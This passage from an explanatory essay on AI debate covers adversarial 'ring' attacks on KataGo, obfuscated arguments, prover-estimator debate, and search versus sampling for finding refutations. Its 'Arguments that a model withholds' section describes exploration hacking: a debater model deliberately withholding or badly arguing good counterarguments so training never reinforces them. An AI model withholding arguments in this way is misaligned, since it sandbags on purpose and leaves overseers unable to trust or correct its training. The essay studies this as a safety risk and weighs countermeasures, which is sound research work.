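Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, looked for a lasting defence. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also trained a copy over nine rounds in which it and an attacker each learned to beat the other. The table shows how new attackers did against these defences, along with the original result. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

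| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, practised on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, practised on further positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside those rounds | 512 | 81% |

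The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other attackers in the table all used some version of the ring. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, didn't remove the weakness either. With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

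The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, and the one that won 42% used 26%. Self-play with search had thus missed refutations that a different training setup could find with a fraction of the computation. More search at playing time reduced the attackers' win rates, but not to a safe level. This makes sense if KataGo's value network rates the ring as safe, since the search is then unlikely to examine the moves that capture it.

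The attackers also used search, with 600 simulations per move, so these results are not evidence against search in general. They had the advantage of facing a fixed opponent and using its own network to predict its replies during search. A debate trainer could do something similar by freezing Alice and training a separate Bob only to beat her. The rules of Go guarantee that any win against KataGo is real, but Bob might win by fooling the judge. The trainer would therefore need an independent way to check Bob's wins, such as using questions with known answers.

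The failed defences also suggest that learning one refutation may not be enough. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. A debater trained to notice that roadworks distorted the accident figures might fail to notice when a fuel shortage had the same effect.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which they encountered in debates between people. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has a great many steps, only a few of them are flawed, and neither debater can tell which.

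Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number $X$ and argues that it has none below $X$ and none above. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but saying which would mean narrowing down where a factor lies. Doing this repeatedly would let him factor the number, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time.

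MCTS would be of little use to Bob, because it works by directing the search toward branches that return better values. In an argument with 1,024 steps and one flaw, every branch may look equally sound until the search reaches the flawed step. In that case, it would check 512 steps on average, no fewer than if it picked them at random. A trainer who could run that many checks could instead have the debaters write out the argument and check every step.

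Bob could instead tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that are short enough for a random check to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

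*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by requiring one debater, Alice, to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's computation grows at most polynomially with the length of the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation, and the number of human judgments needed does not grow with its length.

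This guarantee assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step. People's judgments also vary, so the result must not be too sensitive to small changes in how likely they are to agree with a step. If a change of $\varepsilon$ in those probabilities changes the final probability by at most $K\varepsilon$, the number of judgments needed is of order $K^2$. That number does not depend on the argument's length, but with the constants printed in the protocol and $K=1$, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million judgments. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number.

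Having to write everything down is also a serious restriction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when the AI's own reasoning is short, a version people can check may be far too long to write. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Their game works roughly like this:

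1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice predicted the direction of the difference, she earns a reward proportional to its size.
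4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. When the claims are simple enough, the judge settles one directly, and Alice's last reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing even though Bob never has to find the flaw.

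The main result depends on how stable the argument is. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, when each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more robust argument. A chain of $q$ subclaims that must all be true has $\rho=q$. If three studies all support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority, two of them must be wrong to reverse it, so $\rho=1.5$.

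If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on nearly all questions, where $d$ is the number of levels. Against any strategy of hers, honest or not, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta.$$

Bob can make the error term $\eta$ smaller by using more computation. If $\eta$ is small enough, Alice does best by answering correctly.

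Stability also determines how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would catch a single flaw about once in $q^d$ debates. The new game needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. With three subclaims at each of eight levels and $\rho=1.5$, this is about 26 debates instead of 6,561, ignoring constant factors. But Bob's computation grows as $q\,2^{3q}$, which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 10 billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore practical only if Alice can split her argument into a few subclaims at a time.

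The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and a July 2026 revision corrected it. The corrected theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The construction in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions they can't check. A correct claim also loses if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument, such as a long chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

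Search could still help under these rules, since Alice has to choose how to split her claim and which estimate to challenge. For obfuscated arguments, though, changing the rules seems more promising than letting Bob search more.

### Arguments that a model withholds

In exploration hacking, a debater has a refutation available but avoids using it so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that leave out good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

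The search can't evaluate a speech that Bob never writes, just as it can't evaluate a refutation he doesn't know. Bob could also include the road closure among his candidates but argue it badly in the simulations, and the search would then record it as a losing argument.

Buhl and colleagues use the term *exploration guarantees* for the evidence they require against missed rewards. These have the advantage that nobody has to define or detect scheming. But a guarantee is only as useful as the reward, since better exploration against a bad judge may lead to worse answers.

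Buhl and colleagues had only early ideas for how to get such guarantees. A developer could sample many speeches from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. If that speech beats Bob's, he has missed something or held it back, but a worse speech means little, because the trusted model may just be weaker. Another idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. Other proposals use the model's weights or internal workings to predict whether unexplored strategies would pay off. Buhl and colleagues expected that new methods of this kind would be necessary.

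The Go experiments show why a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three attackers did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, but the final attacker could beat every one of those versions. The researchers concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A Bob trained to test Alice could also get stuck, and if he started as a copy of her, he might avoid the same arguments she does.

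A more direct remedy is to let other models or people add candidates to the search. Expert iteration suits this better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually strengthens speeches that the policy itself produced. Distillation can train the policy on any speech that the search selects, whoever wrote it, so another model's speech about the road closure could end up in Bob's training data even if he would never have written it.

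For this to work, the trainer has to give speeches from the outside model a reasonable prior, or the PUCT rule will seldom select the arguments that Bob avoids. The outside model also has to contribute at later turns, because if Bob withholds the footnote, the closure will look worthless.

KataGo's developer used human help of this kind, starting with hand-written positions and adding others as online players discovered them. This protected the program against known attacks but not against new variations. People could suggest objections at the start of a debate, but not at thousands of positions inside a tree. Other models could do that, but models trained on similar text may overlook the same things, and a trusted model much weaker than Bob may not understand the flaw. Outside candidates would therefore make withholding harder without providing the guarantee that Buhl and colleagues want.

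### When search beats plain sampling

Even if the model is willing to make the argument, a trainer has to compare search with simply sampling more debates. Suppose Bob's refutation takes two speeches, which have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ under his policy. Plain sampling needs about $1/(p_1p_2)$ debates to produce both together, so Bob writes about $2/(p_1p_2)$ speeches. A search can sample first speeches and then explore follow-ups to the most promising ones. If it explores $m$ first speeches in depth before finding the refutation, Bob writes roughly

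$$\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{m}{p_2}$$

speeches. For the road closure and the footnote, both probabilities are 1%.

| Method | Speeches by Bob |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 20,000 |
| Search, right first speech explored first | 200 |
| Search, right first speech explored tenth | 1,100 |
| Search, right first speech explored hundredth | 10,100 |

The last row shows that search saves only about half of Bob's speeches when it has no information about which first speech to pursue. The extra work of testing Alice's answers could easily cancel that saving. Search is therefore most useful when a refutation takes several turns and its first step already looks somewhat promising. A value function could identify such a step if it had learned from similar debates that pointing to a gap in the data often helps later. Search would lose most of its advantage if the value function were trained only on debates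 in which Bob never followed up.

If the whole refutation fits in one speech, sampling speeches is as likely to produce it as a tree search that generates the same number. Search can still help identify which speech is the refutation, by checking whether Alice has a good answer that she seldom gives. When her usual answers are close to her best, the trainer would do better to use the extra computation to sample more candidate speeches or, if the judge is noisy, more verdicts.

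Training will reinforce a refutation only if the judge recognises it, whichever method produced it. The comparison should also count what Alice finds with the same computation. If search makes Bob's refutations twice as common but helps Alice even more with her false answers, plain sampling would be the better choice.
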